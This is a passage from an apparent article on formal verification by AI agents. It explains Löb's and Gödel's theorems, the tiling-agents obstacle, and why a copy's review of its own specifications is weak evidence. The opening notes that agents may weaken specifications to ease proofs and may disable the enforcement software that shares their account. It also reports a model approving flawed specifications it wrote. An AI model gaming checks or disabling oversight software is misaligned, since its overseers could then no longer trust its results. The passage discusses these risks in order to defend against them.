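To keep agents from weakening a specification to make a proof easier, the system also has people and other agents review each specification, then uses software to block changes by the agents that write the program. In attack tests, this and other software that enforces the rules failed in six places, which the project then repaired. An agent might still be able to disable the software deliberately, because both run under the same user account. A specification can also be wrong even if it is never changed, so each finished program comes with a list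 of everything its users still have to trust.

The items on such a list still need testing. Krentsel and colleagues propose monitoring software after release, using any failures to correct the requirements and the model, and then verifying the program again.

### Can a system certify its own verifier?

Philipp's Rust checkers certify z3's answers, but their own verification depends partly on z3. The justification is not entirely circular, because the design also relies on Isabelle's kernel, which Philipp has to trust. Two theorems of logic explain why no system can remove the last such assumption by itself.

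A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that if a consistent system includes basic arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms, the system cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would not be good evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

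Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. If □P stands for "T proves P", the theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The argument uses a statement that refers to itself:

1. Construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".
2. If T proves L, it also proves that it does so. By combining this fact with L, it can prove P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
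3. By assumption, T proves □P → P, so it also proves □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T then proves □L as well, and so it proves P.

If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that T is consistent, and Gödel's theorem follows.

Neither theorem prevents a proof assistant from verifying the code of its own kernel. T may well be able to prove that a program accepts only proofs that follow T's rules. Attempting such a proof could have revealed the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, because the kernel was breaking Lean's own rules. However, T cannot prove that its own rules never lead to a contradiction. John Harrison proved this for the logic of the proof assistant HOL Light in 2006, but he had to add a stronger axiom, which one then has to trust.

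Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that build their own successors in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves its goal:

1. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee every situation the successor will face, so it has to approve the rule in general.
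2. It can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b achieves the goal.
3. To conclude that b really achieves the goal, it needs the statement "if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if it can already prove that b achieves the goal. The agent therefore cannot approve the rule for actions it has not examined.

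An agent with a stronger system, which includes the axiom that everything T proves is true, could approve a successor that uses T. But that successor could only approve one with a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

The obstacle is weaker if the successor may use only proofs of at most n symbols. For any statement P, a finite search through all texts of up to that length settles whether one of them proves P. If one does, T can prove P too, and otherwise T can prove that no such short proof exists. Either way, T proves "if P has a proof of at most n symbols, then P is true". The agent can therefore approve a successor with finitely many possible actions, although the agent's own proof may have to be far longer than n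 symbols.

Another reply is to accept high confidence instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. For any computable limit on proof length, the algorithm becomes nearly certain over time that no proof within that limit derives a contradiction from its axioms. However, it is far too slow for practical use.

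A simpler reply is that designers can build in the rule that a successor must keep the same goal and checker. The agent then doesn't have to prove that the checker's logic is sound, because its designers have already decided to trust that logic. This works in practice but doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's question of how an agent could justify the rule by its own reasoning.

An AI system that checks code written by a copy of itself usually doesn't face the obstacle. The copy can supply a proof that a particular program meets its specification, and a proof checker can test that proof no matter who wrote it, so nobody has to prove that the copy is reliable. The obstacle would arise only if the system had to prove, using the same logic as the copy, that everything the copy might prove is true.

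Without a proof, a copy's approval is weak evidence because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. With a proof, those shared mistakes can still affect the specification if copies both write and review it. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), gpt5.3-codex reviewed specifications it had written and approved 49 of the 191 that had failed at least one concrete test.
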